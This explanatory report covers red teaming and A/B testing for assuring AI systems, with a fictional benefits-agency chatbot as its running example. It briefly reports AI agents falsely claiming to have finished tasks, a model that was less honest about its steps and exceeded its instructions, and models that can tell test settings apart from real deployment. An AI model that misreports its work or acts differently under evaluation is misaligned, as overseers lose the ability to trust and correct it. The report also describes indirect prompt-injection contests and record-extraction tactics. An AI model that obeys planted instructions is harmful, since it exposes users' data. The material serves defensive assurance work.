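# Red teaming and A/B testing as methods for assuring AI software before deployment

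## What are red teaming and A/B testing, and what does assuring AI software involve?

Red teaming and A/B testing are methods of testing AI software. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs and situations that make a system fail. In an A/B test, an organisation assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares what happens in the two groups. The methods developed in different fields, but both can provide evidence for an official or manager deciding whether an AI system is fit for release.

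Suppose a government agency has a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, such as who qualifies, which form to send and when a payment will arrive. It can look up case records, and it runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from large amounts of text. In this fictitious example, the chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a month. It gives wrong advice about eligibility in 4% of them, or 8,000 a month, and discloses another person's data in 1 in 50,000, or about 4 a month. The agency's staff don't know these rates at the outset and would learn them through testing.

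### Assurance and TEVV

Assurance means giving a decision-maker justified confidence in a system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal written mostly from the US Defense Department's AI office, defines it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. No test can show that a system is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much risk the agency will tolerate, and 4 disclosures a month may be too many even if 8,000 pieces of wrong advice are not. The paper also describes an "assurance case", a structured argument that a stated claim about the system is true, with evidence for each step. A test result is one piece of that evidence, and it provides assurance only if it supports a claim.

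The US government calls the activities that check a system TEVV, short for test, evaluation, validation and verification. People use the four words loosely, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tries to distinguish them in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). Evaluation, the broadest term, means determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Verification compares the system with the specification its builders worked from, such as whether a chatbot replies within three seconds and logs every conversation. Validation compares it with the needs of its intended use, such as whether claimants come away with a correct idea of what they can claim, so the validator has to know the user and the context. Testing is one of several methods of evaluation, a strict and repeatable procedure for measuring some characteristic. Much red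 teaming would not count as testing under this definition, because testers improvise, but it would still count as evaluation. These definitions are provisional, and NIST still listed the TEVV document as a draft outline in August 2026.

### Why checking the code is not enough

A conventional test checks whether a program follows a written rule. For example, if claimants with savings above a limit do not qualify, a tester tries an amount just below the limit, one exactly at it and one just above. If the program handles all three correctly, the tester has good reason to expect it to handle other amounts correctly, because the same line of code processes them.

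The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI that consists of human-written rules this way, as software with no special testing problem. Testing is harder with machine learning, in which a model learns its procedure from many examples. The chatbot's advice can be wrong even if its code contains no mistakes, because the advice depends on numerical parameters, possibly billions of them, that nobody wrote and nobody can read as rules.

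The department's guidebook gives five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Outputs are unpredictable in practice, models are sensitive to small changes in input, some models are complex and opaque, their parameter spaces have very many dimensions, and outputs depend in complicated ways on the training data.

AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce a range of behaviour, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST. A claimant who asks the same question twice, word for word, might get a right answer and then a wrong one. A tester therefore learns little from one correct reply and would do better to estimate how often the system answers correctly.

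Sensitivity to small changes is a bigger problem, because testers usually check a system at chosen points and assume that it behaves similarly in between. The Department of Defense compares AI with aircraft, whose limits testers can describe in a few numbers for altitude, speed and weather. Within those limits, an aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. For most machine-learning models, testers have no theory to predict where abrupt changes will occur, and unacceptable behaviour can be scattered across the whole range of inputs. The benefits chatbot might advise a widow correctly about her pension but give her wrong advice when she mentions a part-time job or misspells a word.

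Kapusta and colleagues observe that testers cannot cover all the conditions a learned model may meet, and NIST describes a "combinatorial explosion" of situations that an organisation with limited time might want to evaluate. For example, a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 different 20-word sequences. Even if just one in 10^30 of those were a sensible question, 10^30 questions would remain.

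Some specialists deny that any of this sets AI apart. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa argue that ordinary software has always been unpredictable too. Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that led to several deaths in the 1980s because its software had a race condition, an error that appears, often unpredictably, when operations run in the wrong order. They also cite a 2021 vulnerability in the web server NGINX, where changing a few bytes of input could give an attacker control of the machine. Their other evidence is Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of proving what programs will do. They conclude that AI testing belongs inside the software TEVV that engineers have practised for four decades.

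This seems sound as advice about organisation, even if AI and ordinary software are not equally hard to check. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that would settle such questions for every program, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and sometimes do. For large learned models, NIST considers formal verification generally unachievable. The problems testers find also differ. A race condition comes from a fault in the code, however hard to locate, whereas a language model can give a wrong answer even when every line of code does what its programmer intended.

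### Red teaming

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs deliberately search for a system's flaws and vulnerabilities. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces the name to military war games, where a red team thought like the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan. Cybersecurity specialists then adopted the practice for simulated break-ins. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew of red teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

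The term "red teaming" has become less precise. Many people now picture testers who know what a language model is supposed to refuse and prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy, until it complies. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the practice this way. A companion CSET piece, *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, objects that attacking a model through prompts is more like stress testing than red teaming in the security sense, and that the narrow picture leaves out AI systems that take no prompts. Spring and Bawa reserve the term for evaluation by third parties. The broad definition covers all these practices and does not specify who does the searching.

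At the benefits agency, a red-teamer might pose as a caseworker, type in someone else's reference number, or try to get a stranger's record by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. The red-teamer bases each attempt on what the last one revealed.

### A/B testing

An A/B test is a randomised experiment that gives some users version A and others version B, then compares the two groups on chosen measures. Version A is usually the system already in use. Version B might contain a new model, or the same model with different instructions.

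Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If the agency switched everybody to version B in March and compared March with February, a change in the benefit rules could explain any difference. If claimants chose their own version, the confident ones might all choose the new one. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance apart from the version they use, and analysts can calculate how large a chance difference is plausible. Researchers in agriculture and medicine developed randomised trials in the first half of the twentieth century. Web companies later adopted them to compare pages, search results and advertisements, since a website can assign visitors automatically and record what they do.

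### Benchmarks, penetration tests and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can put the same questions to two systems and compare the scores. NIST has separate draft guidance on benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Because the set is fixed, testers cannot use it to follow up a suspicious answer, and it is poor at catching rare failures. A benchmark of 1,000 questions that resembled the agency's real traffic would turn up about 40 cases of wrong eligibility advice, but would have about a 2% chance of turning up even one disclosure.

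Red-teamers adapt as they go and often attack more than the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, says red teaming aims to go beyond model benchmarks by imitating real attacks on the whole system. For the chatbot, that includes the record lookup, any filters and the web page. Red teaming and other evaluations overlap somewhat. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes red-team testing, or "adversarial probing", from the evaluations it covers, but acknowledges that testers can automate some of it, such as checks on whether a model refuses forbidden requests.

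Penetration testing is closer to red teaming. A penetration tester tries to break into a computer system, typically through known kinds of weakness in its software or configuration. At the agency, the tester would look for a way into the case database through the server and might find none, but the chatbot could still reveal a stranger's record to somebody who asked in the right way. Kapusta and colleagues warn that a penetration team may keep to familiar weaknesses in the application and never examine how a subtly altered input can cause the AI model to make a serious error.

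Monitoring means measuring a system once it is in use, for instance by counting complaints or sampling transcripts. It can show that wrong advice has become more common since last month, but it cannot easily show why, because the users, the questions and the system may all have changed, and no comparison group has stayed with the old version. Field testing is a term NIST uses in its evaluation programme ARIA. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes it as examining how a system behaves in realistic scenarios with human users. A field test need not compare two versions.

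### Whether a failure can happen, and how versions differ on average

Red teamers try to find out whether anyone can produce a given failure, and a single success shows that someone can. An A/B test measures how two versions differ on average among real users, so it requires many conversations, each of which has little effect on the result.

The Department of Defense's guidebook makes a similar distinction between average and worst-case performance. It advises that systems built on machine learning will typically need separate descriptions of the two, which may call for different methods. Traditional designed experiments, in which testers vary the conditions according to a plan, might be enough to describe the average. The department recommends sequential red teaming for the worst case, to find failures "lurking between the design points" of such a plan. In an A/B test, unlike in those experiments,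 real users supply the inputs, but the result is also an average.

Red-team findings and A/B test results cannot replace each other. If a red-teamer gets the chatbot to reveal a stranger's address, the agency learns that disclosure is possible and has one route to close. It does not learn how often ordinary claimants would trigger the same disclosure. The rate of 1 in 50,000 describes ordinary conversations, so a determined attacker might succeed far more often. If an A/B test shows that a new version cuts wrong eligibility advice from 4% to 3%, that would prevent wrong advice in 2,000 conversations a month at full traffic, but the test does not show whether the new version is easier to trick. Both findings could be true of the same chatbot. A version can also please users on average and have a fault bad enough to force its withdrawal, as happened to OpenAI's update of its GPT-4o model in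 April 2025.

### What "before deployment" means

A red team can work on a closed copy of the chatbot, stocked with made-up case records, before any claimant uses the chatbot. A live A/B test can't, because it gets its data from real users. Rao and colleagues date the post-deployment period from when a system goes into "at least partial working operation". By that definition, the chatbot's new version is already deployed on the first day of the test, so for A/B testing "before deployment" can only mean before full release. If the agency sends 5% of its traffic to the new version for a month, that version handles 10,000 conversations, and at a 4% error rate 400 of them contain wrong advice about eligibility.

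Exposing some users to the model early provides evidence that laboratory tests have trouble supplying. Rao and colleagues point out that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for how people behave in real use. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for the most capable general-purpose systems to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. In a live A/B test the model is in real use, so there is no artificial setting for it to detect. However, any failure during the test happens to a real claimant, which is a good reason to have the red team test the closed copy first.

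## How is a red-team exercise on an AI system carried out?

To begin an exercise on its closed copy of the chatbot, the agency would write down what could go wrong and for whom. It would then decide which parts the testers may attack and how much access they get, recruit the testers and let them probe. Its staff would then grade the replies, identify recurring failures, rank them, fix the chatbot and test it again. The choices made at each step change the findings. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed exercises in industry and research and warned that presenting such a loosely defined activity as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They also wrote a bank of questions to help organisers plan.

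### Exercises from 2022 to 2026

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early, detailed account of a red-team exercise by the AI developer Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to get a chatbot to say harmful things. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks.

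The researchers tested four types of model, each at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The first was a plain model. The second, a prompted model, was given examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in its prompt. The third, a filtered model, generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The researchers trained the fourth, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to write replies that the scoring model would rate highly.

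The filtered models were the hardest to attack, partly because they gave evasive answers. By the scoring model's ratings, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types did not. The workers' own ratings did not show this trend, and RLHF training aims to raise the scoring model's ratings, so the evidence for the trend is weaker than it first appears. The prompted models did no better than the plain ones, although the same researchers had found the prompt effective in earlier tests with fixed questions.

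Microsoft's red team works mostly on finished products. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Its specialists play ordinary users as well as attackers. They have posed as people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. They also tested an image generator for gender bias by sending it each prompt 50 times and labelling the gender of the people in the images. One prompt asked for a secretary talking to a boss. The paper gives lessons and case studies but no failure rates, so it is more useful for planning an exercise than for estimating how often products fail.

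Other exercises have targeted agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as an email account or a database. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, instead of addressing the agent directly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest on Gray Swan AI's platform. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated settings, and more than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones.

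*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest on the same platform. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benefits chatbot would be open to the same kind of attack if it read text that claimants had written, such as a letter in a case file.

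### The threat model

A threat model is a statement of who might cause or suffer harm, by what route, and with what access and skill. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) recommend that organisers identify the risk in each area they test, who would suffer from it, and who or what would cause it. Microsoft's team starts with the damage, such as a leaked record, and works backwards to how someone could cause it. The team has found that this produces more realistic results than starting from a list of attacks.

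For the benefits chatbot, one threat model might describe an abusive former partner who wants a claimant's new address. He knows her name and date of birth, has no technical skill and can use only the public web page. Another might describe a widow who asks an honest question about her pension and gets wrong advice. Testers would behave very differently in the two roles. If the agency modelled only the former partner, it could finish the exercise without learning anything about the 8,000 pieces of wrong advice a month.

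The success rate also depends on how much the organisers assume an attacker knows. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and told them exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would usually know less, so the researchers treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks in a single turn. They did not study attackers who adapt over several turns, and such attackers might succeed more often.

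*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red teams for neglecting realistic threat models. It recommends that they follow cybersecurity red teams, which build profiles of particular kinds of attacker and update them as new intelligence and system data come in. A benefits agency, for example, may already have much of the information for such profiles in its fraud investigators' files. For high-risk systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) advises organisers to record whether the imagined attacker is an insider, which tools the attacker can access, whether testers may deceive staff, and what counts as success.

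### The model, the product or the agent

Testers can attack a bare model, a product that surrounds the model with filters and instructions, or an agent with tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the choice matters because a red team tests a bare model for whether a prompt produces harmful text, but tests an agent for whether a sequence of inputs leads to a harmful action. If an agent answered politely while sending private data to a stranger, a team that read only its replies would miss the leak.

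*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field focuses too much on models. AI companies mostly test systems they have already built, when it is late to question the plan behind them. But many failures come from how a model, its users and its surroundings interact, or from decisions that people made before writing any code. Testers who only send prompts to the model will miss these failures.

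The paper proposes red teaming at two levels. Micro-level red teaming examines the model, while macro-level red teaming follows the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for example, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, and at retirement, what happens to the stored data. Findings at each level should guide the work at the other.

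The paper reports no exercise of its own, but Microsoft's work supports the claim that testing only the model misses flaws in the wider system. When the company's red team examined an AI service that processed videos, it found an outdated video component that could give an attacker access to internal resources through a specially made file, a flaw that prompting the model would not have revealed. The case for covering all seven stages is harder to assess. A team that questions everything from the original idea to the disposal of data is doing much of an organisation's risk management. The paper acknowledges that coordinating this would be difficult and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to AI.

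Suppose a red-teamer at the benefits agency gets a stranger's record by typing the stranger's reference number. If the exercise covers only the model, the team would report that the model should have refused, and the agency might instruct it to refuse more firmly. A system-level team would also ask why the lookup service released the record. If the service returns any record the model requests, the agency could restrict the service to the record of the claimant who has logged in. The model then couldn't fetch a stranger's record, however the request was worded.

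### Access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. Testers might get an early model with no safety measures, a model with some of them, a nearly finished system with most of them, or the live product. Testing the early model shows developers the underlying risks, but the results may be out of date by release. The live product has every protection, including staff who detect misuse and suspend accounts, but by then the public is using it too.

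The agency's closed copy would closely match the finished chatbot. If the real service locks a user out after several failed lookups and the copy does not, the exercise will make the chatbot look easier to attack than it is. The agency might still switch off some protections for part of the exercise to learn what would happen if they failed.

The interface also affects what testers can do and see. Testers with a direct programming connection can send thousands of prompts, while those who use the public web page see what a claimant would see. Some of OpenAI's testers used a special platform that showed several replies side by side, making them easier to compare.

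### Experts, the public and automated attackers

Experts cost the most per attempt but can recognise failures that other people would miss. Microsoft brought in specialists to judge answers in technical fields that its own team could not assess. At the benefits agency, an experienced caseworker would notice that the chatbot had applied last year's savings limit. Ahmad and colleagues warn that organisations with few resources may not be able to run this kind of exercise at scale.

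A crowd can make far more attempts, although the effort is uneven. About 50 of Anthropic's crowd workers produced around 80% of the attacks. Some workers kept reusing one sentence pattern, which helped them finish more paid tasks. The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get malicious code from the models, and Anthropic's own staff found a successful type of role-playing attack that was missing from the workers' data.

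Open contests can attract a few unusually skilled attackers. In the 2026 contest, four participants each wrote a family of attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models with only small changes. Contests are also cheap per attempt. The $40,000 prize pool came to about 15 cents an attempt, or $4.60 a successful attack, whereas Anthropic paid most of its workers $1.50 to $1.90 a conversation. These figures leave out the costs of staff, computing and grading.

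Once set up, automated red teaming costs little per attempt and suits repeated tests. It also spares people from reading some disturbing material. Its main weakness is that it mostly searches for what its designers specified. Organisers often combine methods, for example by having people write the first attacks and a model produce variations.

| Team | Cost | Coverage | Flaws it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
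| Experts | High per attempt | Few attempts, but testers can follow up anything odd | Wrong specialist advice; attacks that combine several parts of a system |
| General public | Low per attempt, plus the cost of running the event | Many approaches, with most attempts from a few people | Failures the organisers had not thought of; occasionally an attack that works widely |
| Automated | Lowest per attempt after set-up | Thousands of variations on a stated goal | Variants of known weaknesses; failures that appear only in some repeats |

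### How automated red teaming works

In the usual loop, an attacker model proposes an input and the target answers it. A grader, often a third model, scores the answer by how closely it matches the unwanted behaviour. The attacker receives the score and writes a new input, and the loop continues until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The feedback can make a big difference. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had no success with attacks that their attacker model wrote in a single pass, so they added a loop to refine them.

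The grader's mistakes distort the final count and misdirect the attacker's search. If the grader gives a low score to a reply that reveals half an address, the attacker may abandon an approach that would soon have revealed all of it. If the grader mistakes an invented address for a real one, the attacker will keep collecting invented addresses. This is a realistic worry because Ganguli and colleagues found that some of the personal details their models disclosed appeared to be made up.

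Suppose the loop makes 10,000 attempts on the benefits chatbot and 20 of them reveal a record. Suppose also that the grader catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. It will flag 18 real disclosures and about 100 false ones, so the measured attack success rate will be 1.2% when the true rate is 0.2%. Staff who checked every flagged reply could remove the false alarms, but they would not find the two disclosures that the grader missed.

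### Instructions

Even an automated exercise depends on instructions that people write. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, the range of harms covered, and whether they included examples. To measure the effect of such differences, they rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three areas of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. They kept the attacker model and the loop the same and launched 100 attacks per version against each of five target models, or 22,500 in all.

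The attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad area such as physical harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category, and 17.3% when they named one specific harm. The differences were larger for some targets. On GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded model, the success rate of attacks aimed at physical harm fell from 13.9% to about 5% when the instructions were more specific, apparently because the specific requests triggered refusals.

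Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for instructions without them. The rate was lower for instructions that defined harm (15.1%) than for those that did not (18.7%). Both comparisons are less reliable because the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

A report of few failures might therefore reflect the testers' instructions as much as the system. If the agency's instructions mention only privacy, for example, its testers may never ask about a pension. Feffer and colleagues argue that organisers should disclose what they told the testers.

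### Grading the outputs

Graders have to decide what counts as a failure, and people often disagree about it. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks again. On the five-point scale, agreement was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Microsoft's team found that language models can grade simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

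For agents, a program can check part of the result. In the 2026 contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored how well the final reply concealed it. In the 2025 contest, grading was automated, but participants could appeal to human experts.

Graders also need to check more than the agent's own account of what it did. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. The benefits agency should therefore check the lookup service's log as well as the chatbot's replies, since the chatbot might fetch a stranger's record without mentioning it.

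The agency could make disclosures easier to grade by giving each made-up record in the closed copy a unique name and number. A simple program could then search the replies for those names and numbers, although it might miss a paraphrased disclosure. A grader who knows the eligibility rules would still have to check for wrong advice.

The organisers must also decide what to count as an attempt. Participants in the 2026 contest could try an attack privately and ask for a judgement only when it looked promising. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted for judging. Anyone comparing success rates between exercises needs to know which attempts each one counted.

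### Reproducing and ranking the findings

An attack that works once may not work again. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that many were unreliable even against the model they had originally worked on. A few failed reruns do not show that a finding was due to chance alone. If an attack works 10% of the time, the chance that every rerun fails is about 35% with ten reruns and about 0.5% with fifty.

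Testers must save the exact conversation so that the test can be rerun. Ahmad and colleagues also ask them to record the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for the rating. The developer then has to decide whether the behaviour breaks an existing policy. Sometimes no policy covers it, and the developer has to write one.

The ranking should account for how bad the harm would be, how often it might happen and how much effort it takes to cause. Microsoft's team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it. At the benefits agency, a disclosure that anyone could cause by mistyping a reference number would rank above one that takes an expert forty messages to produce. A rare disclosure that puts someone in physical danger is harder to compare with a common error about which form to send. The testers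 can supply facts for that decision, but an official responsible for the service should make it.

### Fixing and retesting

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams fix them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends dividing the final report into immediate fixes, structural changes and risks that the organisation accepts. The agency might switch off record lookups for a week, rebuild the permissions behind them, and accept that the chatbot will sometimes give a vague answer about a rare benefit. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* agrees that an organisation need not fix everything, but warns that an exercise is only for show unless someone tracks the findings and checks that the fixes have not caused new problems.

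A retest usually starts with the attacks that worked before. OpenAI did this on a larger scale for its image generator DALL-E 3 by having a language model write many more prompts based on the red-teamers' examples, then building an automatic test from the results. Such a test is easy to repeat after every update, but it covers only attacks that resemble the old ones. Dziemian and colleagues point out that new, adaptive attacks have beaten defences for which the reported attack success rate had been zero. The agency would learn more if some testers were new and could see what it had changed. Microsoft ran several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 language models for similar reasons.

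The retest should also include ordinary questions, because the repair could make the chatbot refuse them. Anthropic's filtered models were hard to attack partly because they avoided answering. If the repaired chatbot refused to answer any message that contained a reference number, it would block the attack but also turn away claimants asking when their payment would arrive.

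## What can a red-team result show, and what can it not?

If a red-teamer gets the benefits chatbot to reveal a stranger's address, and a colleague repeats the conversation with the same result, they have shown that this version can reveal addresses, even if every later test finds nothing. An exercise that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may be unable to reveal an address or the testers may not have found the wording that would make it do so. That result proves little by itself, but it can be strong evidence if the agency knows how good its testers are at finding failures that exist.

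Microsoft's red team found that a model that accepts images as well as text usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers laid the instructions over a picture. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* does not state whether the team found this failure before the model's release. Feffer and Sinha reviewed six early exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude models. Two of the six involved six to seven months of red teaming before release. All six revealed problematic behaviour, and none ended in a decision to withhold the model.

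There is little public evidence that red teaming has stopped a release. The closest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but held back on 28 September. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026). She also said it was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reported that the concerns came from "internal testing" and that the model had also gone beyond what it was asked to do. None of these journalists describes the testing as adversarial, so the case shows that tests can stop a release, but not that red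 teaming stopped this one.

### How much a clean run can rule out

In the simplest kind of test, testers draw n conversations at random from ordinary use and find no failures. If the chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the approximation is called the "rule of three". *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

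For the benefits chatbot, 1,000 clean conversations give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, or about 600 failures a month. A chatbot with more failures than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, but this does not mean that 600 failures are likely.

Whether 1,000 conversations are enough depends on how common the failure is. If the agency drew just 75 eligibility questions at random and the chatbot answered all of them correctly, the agency could rule out a 4% rate of wrong advice. Disclosures are much harder to rule out because they are so rare. To rule out a rate of 1 in 50,000, the agency would need about 150,000 conversations without a disclosure.

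Published test sets have the same limitation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them, the largest with 2,100 items. To have more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 299 prompts if the system fails on 1% of prompts, but almost 30,000 if it fails on 1 in 10,000. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to detect the 1% rate this reliably, but none is large enough for the lower rate.

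The expected number of failures in use is the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries, so it also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates this number under three definitions, using 9,000 replies from each model to 90 prompts. The narrowest definition covers only harmful replies. A wider one adds replies in which the model failed to refuse, and the widest also adds gibberish. The agency would similarly have to decide whether a correct answer with an out-of-date phone number counts as wrong advice.

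*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains that the 3/n bound assumes that every conversation has the same chance of failing and that one result does not affect another. Test questions often break the second assumption because people write them in families. If the agency's 1,000 questions were 100 questions with ten wordings each, a chatbot that got one wording right would probably get the other nine right too. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 questions count as about 526 independent questions, and the bound rises from 600 failures a month to roughly 1,100. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for formal reports.

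Developers do not always publish enough for a reader to calculate any bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 paper, examines one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. It reports that OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, whereas Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. A reader who put those counts into the 3/n formula would get a meaningless answer. A bare "0%" is worse, because it may be rounded. If the agency rounded 0.4% down to zero, the figure would hide 800 failures a month.

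Testers who do find failures still want to know how likely it is that other kinds remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers draw inputs at random and keep recalculating an upper limit on the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure not yet seen. Testing stops when the limit falls below a threshold the organisation has chosen. The method controls the risk of stopping too soon, but no fixed number of tests would be enough for every system, because a system might have a vast number of rare faults that together cause frequent failures. The method also requires the inputs to be independent draws from one distribution, so it does not apply directly to a red team that changes its approach after every reply.

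### Why a red team's success rate is not a rate of harm in use

Red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so their success rate doesn't estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. If 30 of 1,000 attempts got the chatbot to reveal a record, the attack success rate would be 3% for those testers and those attacks. Applying that rate to 200,000 conversations a month would give 6,000 disclosures, when the real number is about 4.

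A red-team exercise that finds no failures can make a system look safer than it is. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one mix of inputs sets no limit on the failure rate for another mix, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. All the failures might lie among inputs the testers rarely tried.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This is expected, because the sets were designed to imitate attackers, and the prompts may resemble real attacks more closely. Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

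Counting red-team attempts also overstates the size of the test. A tester who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has carried out one campaign, which Kaur counts as one trial. Ten such campaigns are ten trials, despite containing 1,000 messages. If all ten failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed is 26%. Campaigns count as separate trials only if they share no information and have different testers, or at least fresh starts.

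### When a null result is evidence

Kaur's work, a single-author preprint of July 2026 from the research arm of the security company APIsec, includes a way to calculate what a null result is worth. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Let q1 be the chance that a probe elicits harm from an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that the same probe elicits harm from an acceptable one. Then n independent probes will all fail with probability (1 − q1)^n against the unsafe system and (1 − q0)^n against the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of the null result is therefore

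((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the null result favours the acceptable system. For an adaptive red team, a "probe" in this formula is a whole campaign.

Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe chatbot and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. The campaign would then fail 10% of the time if the chatbot is unsafe and 90% of the time if it is acceptable, a likelihood ratio of 1/9. If the campaign fails, an official who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the chatbot is unsafe at 10%.

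With q1 still at 0.9, q0 could rise to 0.85 if the graders counted any muddled or impolite reply as a success, since a persistent tester can get one from almost any chatbot. The ratio would then be 0.1/0.15, or 2/3, and the same official should still put the chance that the chatbot is unsafe at 40%. Even five failed campaigns of this sort would be weaker evidence than one failed campaign of the earlier sort.

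| q1 (unsafe system) | q0 (acceptable system) | Failed campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1/9 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 1/81 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 2/3 | 40% |
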